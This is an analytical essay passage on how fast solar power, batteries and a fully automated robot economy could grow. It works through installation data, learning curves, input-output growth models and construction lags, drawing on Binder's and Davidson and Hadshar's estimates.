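The world installed 17 GW of solar panels in 2010, 51 GW in 2015, 146 GW in 2020 and 698 GW in 2025, according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* from the IEA's solar programme, IEA PVPS. Other estimates for 2025 are nearer 650 GW, mostly because China reports many large solar farms by the power they can send to the grid, which is less than the rated power of their panels. Total installed capacity grew about twelvefold between 2015 and 2025, or 28% a year, which is close to the rate in the first law but considerably slower than its growth before 2015.

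Annual solar installations rose 93% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. The research firm BloombergNEF expects them to fall 10.8% in 2026, from its 2025 figure of 655 GW to 584 GW, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). That would be the first decline in more than twenty years. China accounts for all of the expected decline, with installations falling from 383 to 271 GW there and rising from 272 to 313 GW in the rest of the world, according to BloombergNEF figures in DonanımHaber's *BloombergNEF, 2026'da güneş enerjisi kurulumlarının düşmesini bekliyor* (2026).

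China's record year for solar in 2025 was partly a rush to beat a deadline. From June the government replaced fixed prices for new solar farms with competitive auctions, and developers installed 92 GW in May alone, according to pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025). China's official count for the first nine months of 2026 was 111 GW, down from 240 GW a year earlier. Some of that drop came from developers having built projects early to beat the deadline, but Chinese analysts also blame a grid that can't absorb much more midday power. IEA PVPS reports that in a growing number of countries the main obstacles are now permits, grid connections and the risk of having to switch panels off or sell at negative prices.

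Claims that solar has stopped accelerating deserve caution, because similar forecasts by the IEA have repeatedly been wrong. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, discusses a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra of the agency's successive forecasts. Each forecast showed annual installations staying flat, but they rose each time. More recently, forecasts have been too high. In early 2025, BloombergNEF forecast 753 GW of installations for 2026, 29% more than it now expects.

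Whether the second law has held depends on how one counts energy. By the Energy Institute's current method, solar passed 1% of world energy in about 2023. Annual installations have since risen by half and then started to fall, close to what Kramer and Haigh predicted. By the institute's older, fuel-equivalent method, solar passed 1% in about 2019, and annual installations then grew sixfold. By that method, the prediction was wrong for six years, when most of today's solar capacity was installed.

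### Idle factories

Kramer's explanation held up less well than his prediction, because solar manufacturers did not avoid overcapacity. Chinese factories could make 1,089 GW of solar modules (finished panels) a year but made 575 GW, according to OPIS's *China's Solar Growth to Slow Amid Rising Overseas Demand* (2026). *Top ten solar manufacturers shipped over 500GW of modules in 2025* (Ramadan, 2026) estimates that 35% to 40% of module capacity worldwide is idle, and attributes the excess to companies expanding quickly to secure market share. In the resulting price war, the ten largest manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to IEA's *Recent trends*, and investment in new solar factories more than halved.

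So solar growth became roughly linear only after the industry had built far more factories than it could use. This matters for the fast forecasts because manufacturers can now produce more panels than customers will buy. In 2026 the world is installing fewer panels than in 2025, although its factories could make many more. Some of the idle production lines are probably obsolete, but panel production clearly isn't limiting solar power at present.

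Battery storage has grown faster still. Developers added 108 GW in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, and the installed total reached eleven times its 2021 level, according to IEA figures. The total therefore doubled every 14 months, close to the annual doubling in the fast forecasts. Storage grew this fast by drawing on a much larger industry that already made batteries for cars, just as wartime aircraft production drew on car factories. Electric vehicles still take more than 70% of lithium-ion batteries and grid storage a little over 15%, according to IEA (2026). Total deployment of lithium-ion batteries rose sixfold between 2020 and 2025, doubling about every two years. Here too, factories could make more than three times as many cells in 2024 as customers wanted, according to IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025* (2026).

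### Learning curves

Growth can continue for a long time if it keeps making the product cheaper. A learning curve describes an industry whose costs fall by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles, a regularity also known as Wright's law. If x is everything the industry has ever made, the cost of the next unit is

C(x) = C₁ x^(−b)

and each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). For solar panels that fraction has been at least 20%, which makes b about 0.32. A 2020 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium gives 10% to 20% as typical across industries and 18% for batteries. It calculates that if solar power grew 5,000-fold, its cost would fall about 15-fold at a 20% learning rate and about 75-fold at 30%.

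Cheaper panels attract more buyers, whose orders make panels cheaper again, but the strength of this loop depends on how much buyers respond to price. If price is proportional to x^(−b), where x is cumulative output, and a 1% price cut raises annual sales by ε percent, then annual sales are proportional to x^(bε). Cumulative output therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to x^(bε − 1). This rate stays constant only if bε = 1, which for solar means that ε must be about 3. Electricity demand is much less responsive to price. The estimates in Reflective Disequilibrium are mostly between 0.3 and 1, even over several years. At ε = 1, each doubling of cumulative output would reduce the percentage growth rate by almost 40%.

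Solar avoided this slowdown for twenty years because it was taking customers from coal and gas. Once its price fell below theirs in a new market, a small further cut could multiply sales. That source of growth runs out as solar becomes the usual choice for new power plants. Learning then slows too, because each doubling of installed capacity takes longer. The world has nearly 3,000 GW of panels, so if it adds 600 GW a year, the next doubling takes five years and the one after that takes ten. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) forecasts further cost reductions on the assumption that solar deployment keeps growing 30% a year, but installed capacity will grow by only about 20% in 2026.

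Solar module prices have recently fallen by more than learning would explain. Capacity grew about 2.5-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, which at a 20% learning rate should have cut costs by a quarter. Prices fell by about half because manufacturers with idle factories were selling at a loss.

### When total demand doubles every year

Growth in mobile phones did not slow at Kramer's 1% mark. Kramer argued that this was because phones last for years instead of decades, and because demand for communication could grow far beyond what landlines had supplied, while demand for energy expanded much less easily. In an industrial explosion, demand for energy would expand as easily as demand for communication did.

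Suppose that total energy demand grows at a rate d, and that a technology's share of it, s, follows a logistic curve. The technology's output then grows at a rate of

g = k(1 − s) + d

World electricity demand now grows about 3% a year. At that rate, with k at 0.25, a technology's growth rate would fall from 0.28 when it was tiny to about 0.055 when it had 90% of the market. If demand doubled every year, d would be 0.69, and the technology's growth rate would fall only from 0.94 to 0.72, so it would keep most of its initial growth rate even as it approached the limit of its market share.

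After ten annual doublings, the plants in use at the start would make up only about a thousandth of the total, even if all of them were still running. Putting all of today's idle factories to work would less than double solar output, which is less than one year's growth at that pace.

But the equation takes d as given. Growing demand for power doesn't create the means of supplying it, or remove the local obstacles that Jakhmola and colleagues list, such as land conflicts, opposition from residents and difficulty connecting new plants to the grid. These obstacles probably depend more on how much people try to build each year than on solar's share of the market, so faster growth could make them worse.

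Learning might also work differently at that speed. Annual doubling would cut solar costs by 20% a year if those costs depended only on experience. But a comparison of 62 technologies, which Reflective Disequilibrium cites in support of Wright's law, found that the law predicted costs only slightly better than assuming a steady fall over time. The effects of experience and time are hard to tell apart because output in most industries has grown exponentially. Some learning comes from making more panels, and some from research and from watching how panels hold up after years outdoors. AI could speed up the research, but it would still have to wait, or find a substitute for waiting, to learn how a new panel ages.

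## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

Solar power could double every year for a decade only if the economy that buys the electricity and supplies the steel, glass and machinery also doubled every year. How fast an economy can double depends on how much of its output it needs to build a second copy of everything used to produce that output.

### Growth when factories can make workers

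A country with a fixed workforce has little use for extra machines. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. An automated economy could instead put most of its output into expansion.

Comparing a country's yearly output with its capital stock gives a rough idea of the possible speed. The United States produced about $19.5 trillion of goods and services in 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in its first part, puts the business equipment, buildings and public infrastructure used to produce them at about $34 trillion. If the country had turned a year's output into more capital of the same kind, the stock would have grown by about 57%, minus less than 10% for wear. At that rate, roughly 0.5 a year, the stock would double every 17 months. The calculation is crude, because hospitals and restaurants can't produce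 turbines and somebody would have to run the new machines. But it explains why estimated doubling times of about a year are common.

Economists often assume that output is proportional to K^α, where K is the amount of capital. With a fixed workforce, α is around a third, so doubling the capital adds only about a quarter to output. If capital includes the workers, α could be 1, and growth would never have to slow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that this is a "knife-edge" assumption, because diminishing returns eventually set in if α is even slightly below 1.

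Diminishing returns to capital would eventually slow growth, but this can take a long time. If output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital, and owners reinvest everything, the growth rate is proportional to K^(α−1). With α at 0.95, ten doublings of capital would reduce the growth rate by 29%. With α at 0.9, they would halve it, so an economy that began by doubling every year would be doubling every two years by the time its output had grown 500-fold. Diminishing returns rule out endless exponential growth, which few people expect, but they would matter within ten doublings only if α were well below 1. That could happen if land, ore or some other input that factories can't make became scarce.

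### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Applying his method to a real country requires an input-output table, an official account of what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners then used the tables to study how quickly industry could prepare for another war.

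The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its first table in 1964, for the year 1958. It now updates the tables every year for 71 industries and roughly every five years for 405, according to BEA's *100 Years, the Centennial of the Survey of Current Business* (2020).

Von Neumann's condition for steady growth is

x = Ax + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A holds the current inputs each industry uses up to make one unit of output, such as the electricity that goes into a tonne of aluminium. B holds the capital each industry needs per unit of yearly output, such as the smelter. Ax is therefore what production uses up, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. Together they use all output, so nothing is left for people to consume.

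An economy with two industries, power and machines, shows how this works. Each unit of power uses up 0.1 units of power. Each unit of machines uses up 0.2 units of power and 0.1 units of machines. The capital consists entirely of machines: 2 for each unit of yearly power output and 0.5 for each unit of yearly machine output. If p is the output of power and m the output of machines, then

p = 0.1p + 0.2m

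m = 0.1m + g(2p + 0.5m)

The first equation gives p = 0.222m, so this economy makes about two units of power for every nine of machines. Putting that into the second equation gives 0.9 = g(0.444 + 0.5), so g is about 0.95 a year and the economy doubles in just under nine months.

If power plants needed 4 machines per unit instead of 2, g would fall to about 0.65 and the doubling time would rise to 13 months. Power makes up less than a fifth of this economy's output by number of units, but its plants take nearly half of all new machines. Even a small industry can slow the whole economy's growth if it needs a lot of capital, so the fast forecasts depend heavily on the cost of energy equipment.

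Working hours matter even more. If every machine ran for twice as many hours a week, each unit of output would need half as much capital, and g would double to 1.9. Current inputs per unit of output would stay the same, because a tonne of aluminium takes the same amount of electricity at any hour. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, g would fall by 0.1.

The same principle applies to an economy with hundreds of industries, though there is too much arithmetic to do by hand. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in linear algebra, guarantees that there is one mix of industries that can grow together at the maximum rate. An economy with a different mix, such as today's, needs several years to approach that mix.

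### Annual doubling from American data

Binder took A from the 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set, and B from official estimates of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. He kept 398 industries, subtracted wear, and added the roads, water systems and public power plants that businesses rely on. He assumed that machines did all the work but production methods stayed as they were in 2017.

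Binder then added two new industries to supply the labour, one making robots and the other running data centres. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because companies build few of them and do much of the engineering to order. He assumes they would cost $30,000 each if mass-produced, because a robot needs much the same parts as a car. Tesla aims for under $20,000, and the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would recover its cost in six weeks.

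The cost of computing is harder to estimate. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, though Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that and run around the clock, so it could replace about 130 people working ordinary hours. Including its share of the data centre, the server costs $425,000, less than three weeks of those people's wages at $70,000 a year each.

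The growth rates below come from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and don't yet include construction delays. The last two columns give doubling times.

| How long plants run | Free labour | Central labour costs | Tenfold labour costs | Doubling, central | Doubling, tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |
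| Near-continuously, as in an emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

The emergency figures are based on a Census Bureau survey that asks managers how much their plants could produce in a national emergency. For the last row, Binder scaled output up to 168 hours a week with no stoppages. He expects a robot economy to fall between the two. Robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people, but furnaces would still need relining.

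In Binder's own figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by more than 40% in every row, though he writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that it would not affect growth significantly. The tenfold column may also describe the first years of AGI better. At his central costs, machines would replace a worker for about 8% of the worker's wage. At ten times those costs, the figure would be about 80%, which is roughly what AI that can do people's work "at a competitive cost" would mean when it first arrived. Binder expects the cost to fall to a fraction of that within a year, in which case the slower growth would not last long.

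In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction would rise from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17%, and basic metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Making robots would account for only 1.4% of output and running data centres for 0.5%. Because these shares are so small, even free labour would raise the growth rate only slightly above the central case.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using coarser international data and assuming plants run as they do now. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he thinks are faulty, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. French industry seems unlikely to be able to copy itself 70% faster than German industry. The spread is probably due more to differences in how each country's statisticians value capital, and the American figure could easily be off by as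 much.

### What construction delays cost

So far new capital has started work the moment someone paid for it. Suppose instead that a unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and that each unit starts work only after a lag of L years. The capital that comes into use today was then paid for out of the smaller economy of L years ago:

dK/dt = a K(t − L)

If K grows steadily at the rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(−gL). Substituting this gives

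g = a e^(−gL)

The unknown g appears on both sides because the faster the economy grows, the more growth it loses by waiting. The table gives solutions for *a* = 1 and for capital that is twice as productive.

| Lag | g if a = 1 | Doubling time | g if a = 2 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8 months | 2.00 | 4 months |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
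| 5 years | 0.27 | 2.6 years | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
| 10 years | 0.17 | 4.0 years | 0.22 | 3.1 years |

An economy can double in less time than it takes to build a single plant, because it always has many plants under construction and starts more every month. The average lag between spending money on a plant and the plant starting to produce is also only about half the construction time, because the spending is spread over the whole job, from pouring the foundations to installing the controls.

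This partly answers the sceptical reader of the 2023 debate, who objected that power plants take 5 to 10 years to build. If every investment in the economy were that slow, the average lag would be 2.5 to 5 years. With *a* = 1, the economy would still double every 1.8 to 2.6 years and grow a thousandfold in 18 to 26 years. Long construction times therefore allow very fast growth but rule out the fastest forecasts. They also reduce the effect of better technology. With no lag, doubling *a* halves the doubling time, but with a five-year lag it shortens it by less than a quarter.

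Binder's full model gives buildings and equipment separate lags. With plants running almost continuously, lags of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 a year. Lags of two years for buildings and six months for equipment reduce it to 0.46, a doubling time of 18 months. His main estimate uses lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and also allows for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. The resulting growth rate is 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 14 months, or 0.95 a year if every plant runs every hour of the week. Any consumption would slow growth further.

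A six-month average lag for buildings corresponds to about a year of construction. Most large factories now take one to two years to build, according to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and the fastest take about six months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months, so his main estimate leaves some room for slower construction.

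The delay that matters, though, lasts until a plant produces something useful, which may be long after the builders leave, as it was at Ford's Willow Run bomber plant. American construction has also become less productive. Output per construction worker fell by more than 30% between 1970 and 2020, while productivity in the whole economy doubled, according to Yeh (2025), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Lower output per worker need not mean slower building, and a robot economy would have plenty of workers. But Yeh suggests that stricter land-use rules may have caused the decline by keeping building firms small, and robots would not change those rules.

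### Doublings in four to eight months

American factories of 2017 suited an economy in which labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In the third part of his series, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if its production methods suited its own circumstances, while still using only technology that exists or once existed. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

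The change he trusts most is to stop building things that only people need. A mining company, for example, has offices for its managers, buys payroll services and lunches, and puts cabs on its trucks. The growth rate rises from 0.68 to 0.88 if the offices and staff services are removed and vehicles and industrial buildings cost 10% less because they no longer have to be designed around people. Most of the gain comes from not building offices and commercial buildings.

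Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when investors can borrow at 5%. In an economy that doubles every year, production would have grown a billionfold by the time the machine wore out, so its last 25 years would be worth almost nothing. It would be better to build two flimsy machines now than one durable one. Binder also assumes that AI could run every plant more like the best ones, and that owners would use more labour and less machinery once labour was cheap. With all these changes, the growth rate rises to between 1.28 and 1.41.

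Historical data offer another way to estimate the same effect. Binder calculated the free-labour growth rate from American tables going back to 1947 and found that it has more than halved since then. For seventy years, companies have bought machinery to save on wages, which made each worker more productive but tied up more capital in every tonne of steel. A steel mill from 1947 needs many more workers than a modern one but much less equipment, which is an advantage if the workers are cheap robots.

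He therefore had a computer choose the best production method for each good from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the decades. Robots and computing always come from 2017, but a method's other inputs must come from the same period as the method, so a smelter from 1972 uses legal services from 1972. The computer mostly chose the oldest methods for the heaviest industrial goods.

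| Methods | g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, fastest demonstrated build times | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same without offices and staff services | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Adding better management, short-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
| Best of five years, closest comparisons only, no offices | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Best of five years, all comparable goods, with better management and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

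These results deserve less confidence than the annual doubling. The figures for short-lived equipment include limits on how far each kind of machine or building could be cheapened, and these limits are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The estimate of how readily companies swap machinery for labour comes from studies of small changes in wages, but Binder applies it to a fall of more than 90%. In the historical comparison, a program picks the best of five uncertain numbers for each good, so it will tend to pick numbers that are too favourable. The 1947 capital data are also partly a reconstruction from 1963, and a 1947 motor may be a poor substitute for a 2017 one. The rate of 0.88 is much easier to believe because it requires only that robots don't use offices.

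All the rates in the table assume that AGI eliminates the time spent on permits and that builders everywhere match the fastest times yet demonstrated. Binder also leaves out queues. He allows three months for a large transformer, the time a factory takes to make one, although American buyers now wait two and a half years. This is reasonable if transformer factories have been growing as fast as the rest of the economy, but not for the early years, when demand would suddenly exceed what they could make.

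### Weak points

The calculation depends above all on full automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. That assumes they could all learn the remaining jobs and move to where the jobs were. Even then, production would double only a little over four times. A thousandfold rise would require machines to do all but one task in a thousand. In a preliminary model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, where slowly improving labour still does some essential tasks, automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

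Measuring in dollars causes less trouble than one might expect. If the price of every machine doubled, the machines owned by power companies would be worth twice as much, but the machine makers' output would also double in dollars, so g would stay the same. Errors arise when one category covers very different goods. The American tables group iron mines with gold and silver mines, so the calculation counts part of a gold mine among the things a steel mill needs to buy ore. For Ireland, the method gives an absurdly high growth rate of 1.14 because multinational companies report profits there from production that happens elsewhere.

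The way the statistics value capital may be a more serious problem. Binder uses official figures for the depreciated value of each industry's equipment and buildings, and a factory halfway through its life is worth much less than a new one costs. His method is right if old machines produce less in proportion to their lost value, but many machines work almost as well in their fifteenth year as in their first. If existing capital is worth half of what it would cost to replace but produces as much as new capital would, expansion would take twice as much capital as Binder assumes. A young stock of machines would need hardly any replacement, which offsets part of this, but the growth rate would still fall by about two-fifths, and the main estimate would go from a doubling every 14 months to one roughly every two years. The true doubling time is probably between the two, since old machines break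 down more often.

Another limitation is that BEA reports total capital for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder assigns each of his 398 industries the capital needs of its group. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he ran the calculation with 71 industries and got slightly lower rates, 0.71 instead of 0.79 with near-continuous running. He concludes that finer data would probably raise the estimate. Finer data could also lower it by revealing a slow industry that is now averaged with faster ones.

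Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. One commenter on the series thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of the expansion, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder, replying as djbinder, said that chips account for too little of the capital to matter much, and that an economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector. He also accepted that growth could slow a lot if AI needs a thousand times more computing than he assumes, though he didn't expect the slowdown to last.

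The lag equation suggests that Binder's answer about chips works for annual doubling, but not for doubling every five months unless chip plants also become much quicker to build. At a growth rate g, a delay of L years multiplies the effective cost of an item of capital by e^(gL). At a rate of 0.6, a chip plant that took three years to start producing would count as six times its actual cost, which is bearable if such plants are 1% of all capital. At a rate of 1.7, it would count as more than 160 times its actual cost.

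Binder says that Claude helped with every part of the work and that he wrote the appendices, which contain the mathematics and data sources, with heavy AI assistance. In May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and computing and moderately lowered the growth rates. Small inconsistencies remain, such as a combination of delays that gives 0.66 in the first part of the series but appears as 0.63 in the third. None of this would change the answer by much, and anyone can download the American tables and repeat the calculation.

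In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar used a couple of approaches and tentatively concluded that robots building robots with present technology might double their numbers in about a year, rather than a month or a decade. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, with people still doing most of the work of building and installing them.

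## From today's economy to robots that build robots

An economy that could double every year with the right mix of industries won't do so in its first year of full automation. Machinery and basic metals would first have to grow from under 2% of American output to almost a quarter, and until then other industries would have little machinery or metal to expand with. Binder expects that in the meantime investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and building crews, physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted.

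### Time to the first doubling

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple model of this stage. Suppose investors build a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The rest of the economy has a constant yearly output of Y and hands over a share s of it every year. If K is the automated sector's capital and g is the rate at which it can grow by itself, then

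dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, its capital after t years is

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

If each unit of yearly output takes k units of capital, the new sector produces as much as the old economy when K = kY. Total output has then doubled, and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

Americans invest about 13% of GDP in physical capital such as equipment, buildings and housing, and Binder treats this as the most that the new sector could receive. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, roughly the ratio for the US economy today, the first doubling takes about 4.5 years. If the sector received only 0.1% of GDP, the first doubling would take about 12.5 years. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only eight years because each halving requires one extra doubling of the new sector, which takes about 14 months. In the 2017 economy, 0.1% of output was about $20 billion a year. Tesla alone expected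 to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

The growth rate, g, matters much more. With investment at 13%, halving g to 0.3 lengthens the first doubling to 6.9 years, and doubling g to 1.2 shortens it to 2.8 years.

A value of 3 for k is probably too high. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce 0.6 units of new capital from each unit it already has, so it needs only about 1.7 units of capital per unit of output. With that value, the first doubling takes 3.6 years. But the formula is too optimistic in one respect, because under it the new sector can spend its share on anything. Much of today's investment goes into houses and offices, and the builders can't produce machine tools.

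### Why electricity doubles last

Binder's fuller model divides the US economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and how much new capacity it gets. No industry can produce more than its existing plant allows, and people's consumption can't fall below its present level. A computer then finds the fastest path to the planner's goal. The choice of goal hardly affects the path, a result economists call the turnpike theorem. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in twenty years would start by building machine shops and power stations, and switch to shoes near the end.

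Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy. The times below assume that new plants start operating immediately.

| Assumptions | Maximum g | Utilities reach 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as at present | 0.57 | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and chips at central costs, plants run as at present | 0.53 | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
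| Central costs, plants run near-continuously | 0.71 | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

In the last case, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1, close to the one year that the maximum rate implies. By then the economy has almost the right mix of industries.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires that a modest shift of resources is enough. Electricity takes longer to double because the industry is already large and needs a great deal of equipment. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that today's power supply uses about $7.60 of capital per dollar of yearly output, several times the average for industry. The new machine shops therefore need a couple of years to make enough generators, cables and transformers to double the supply.

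Longer working hours help so much partly because existing power stations could produce more. Binder uses Federal Reserve data that put US utilities at 73% of capacity. If factories ran all night, they could use power stations that are now idle at night, without anyone building new ones.

Construction lags slow the first doubling considerably. Here plants run near-continuously, and the same average lag applies to every industry.

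| Average lag between spending and output | First doubling of utilities | Further time to second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 6 months | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 2.2 years |

Binder thinks a lag of about four to six months is realistic. Overall, he estimates that the first doubling would take four to five years and the second about half as long. If people consume half of what the economy produces and the lag is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

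The first doubling takes roughly three years longer for each year of lag. If this also held for longer lags, the first doubling would take about ten years with an average lag of two and a half years, which is typical of a plant that takes five years to build. That is too pessimistic for an economy that could choose solar farms and gas engines over reactors. But the six-month figure is probably too optimistic for the early years, when builders would still be learning to use robots and every utility would want transformers at once. Binder acknowledges that early lags may be longer, but adds that companies may have moved a long way towards automation before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

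The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but Binder finds that converting some of them would speed up the growth of electricity supply by a few months at most, even if builders could recover everything. People are using most of the buildings, and a house contains little that would help anyone build a power station. Converted car plants transformed aircraft production in the Second World War, but the war planners were trying to increase a few products and not the whole energy supply.

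Even the slower results would break records. In China's fastest decade, its electricity use took six years to double. A doubling in four or five years would be somewhat quicker, and the next one, in about two years, would be about three times as fast. Binder's model also assumes a planner who makes no mistakes, knows years ahead how much every industry will need, and has AI and robots that can do all work from the first day. Real investors would start with none of these advantages.

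### From directed workers to robot factories

AI might raise production before there are many robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

In the first, workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they worked, and reorganise the factory based on what it learned. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Their estimate assumes a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, three from running every company as well as the top ones, and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. There is some evidence for the first two factors. In studies, the best workers in a company produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top companies were about three times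 as productive as average ones.

Multiplying these factors probably exaggerates the gain, because top companies do well partly by hiring the best workers and owning better machines. Ten times as much effective labour also wouldn't produce ten times as much aluminium from the same smelters and electricity. Economists often use a formula in which labour counts for about two-thirds of production. By that formula, ten times as much effective labour with the same capital would give a one-time increase in output of a little under fivefold.

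Growth begins to compound with autonomous factories. A network of factories would make parts for machines that made parts for other machines, until together they could reproduce the whole network, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, since most workplaces suit human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect specialised machines to replace them.

They use "nanotechnology" to mean very small machines that can build almost any structure physics permits. They expect it to be faster because small organisms reproduce faster than large ones and have more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them absorb material more quickly. They estimate an eventual doubling time of days or weeks, based on comparisons with insects and rodents. Bacteria copy themselves quickly, but nobody has shown how to make anything that small build a transformer,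 so this stage has the weakest support.

### The starting speed

Davidson and Hadshar reach their starting estimate of about a year in two ways. One starts from US manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they could produce as much capital as they own in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night and using AI to manage them better would cut this to a year or less. The calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which need more capital per dollar of output. Binder's tables include them and still give about a year with near-continuous operation, so the omission may not matter much.

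The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small charge for the factory, whose owners spread its cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, their makers would need a new factory of the same size within that year, and the charge would be ten times higher. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. They give this method less weight.

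Their appendix nevertheless ends with a doubling time of a few years. Binder's results suggest that both figures could be right at different times, with the first doubling taking several years and later ones about a year each.

The number of factory robots is growing far more slowly than either rate today. About 5 million were in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that pace, their number doubles every eight years. The federation expects annual installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, as reported in CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*.

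### How learning would shorten the doublings

If experience halves the cost of a robot, the same factories can make twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar think the cost would halve after one to five doublings in the number of robots. If each halving takes n doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the last. The table applies this to a thousandfold expansion whose first doubling takes a year.

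| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Cost reduction per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 years |
| No learning | 0% | 10 years |

The middle row is close to solar power's track record and to an estimate for the whole economy that Davidson and Hadshar cite. The top row matches the only figure they found for robots, which the investment firm ARK Invest gave without the underlying data. Taken literally, the first three rows imply infinite growth within eight years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration.

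Cheaper robots alone wouldn't produce these results, because robots are such a small part of what Binder's fast-growing economy makes. Power stations, smelters and buildings would have to become cheaper at the same pace, but those industries already have long production histories. Suppose steelmakers have already produced the equivalent of 30 years of their present output. If they doubled production every year, they would need almost five years to double their cumulative total once. Robot makers, who have produced very little, would double theirs several times in those years. Davidson and Hadshar warn that any kind of capital with a poor learning curve could hold back everything else.

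Learning should therefore speed up growth less at first than their range suggests. It could matter more later, once recent production makes up most of what the older industries have ever made.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

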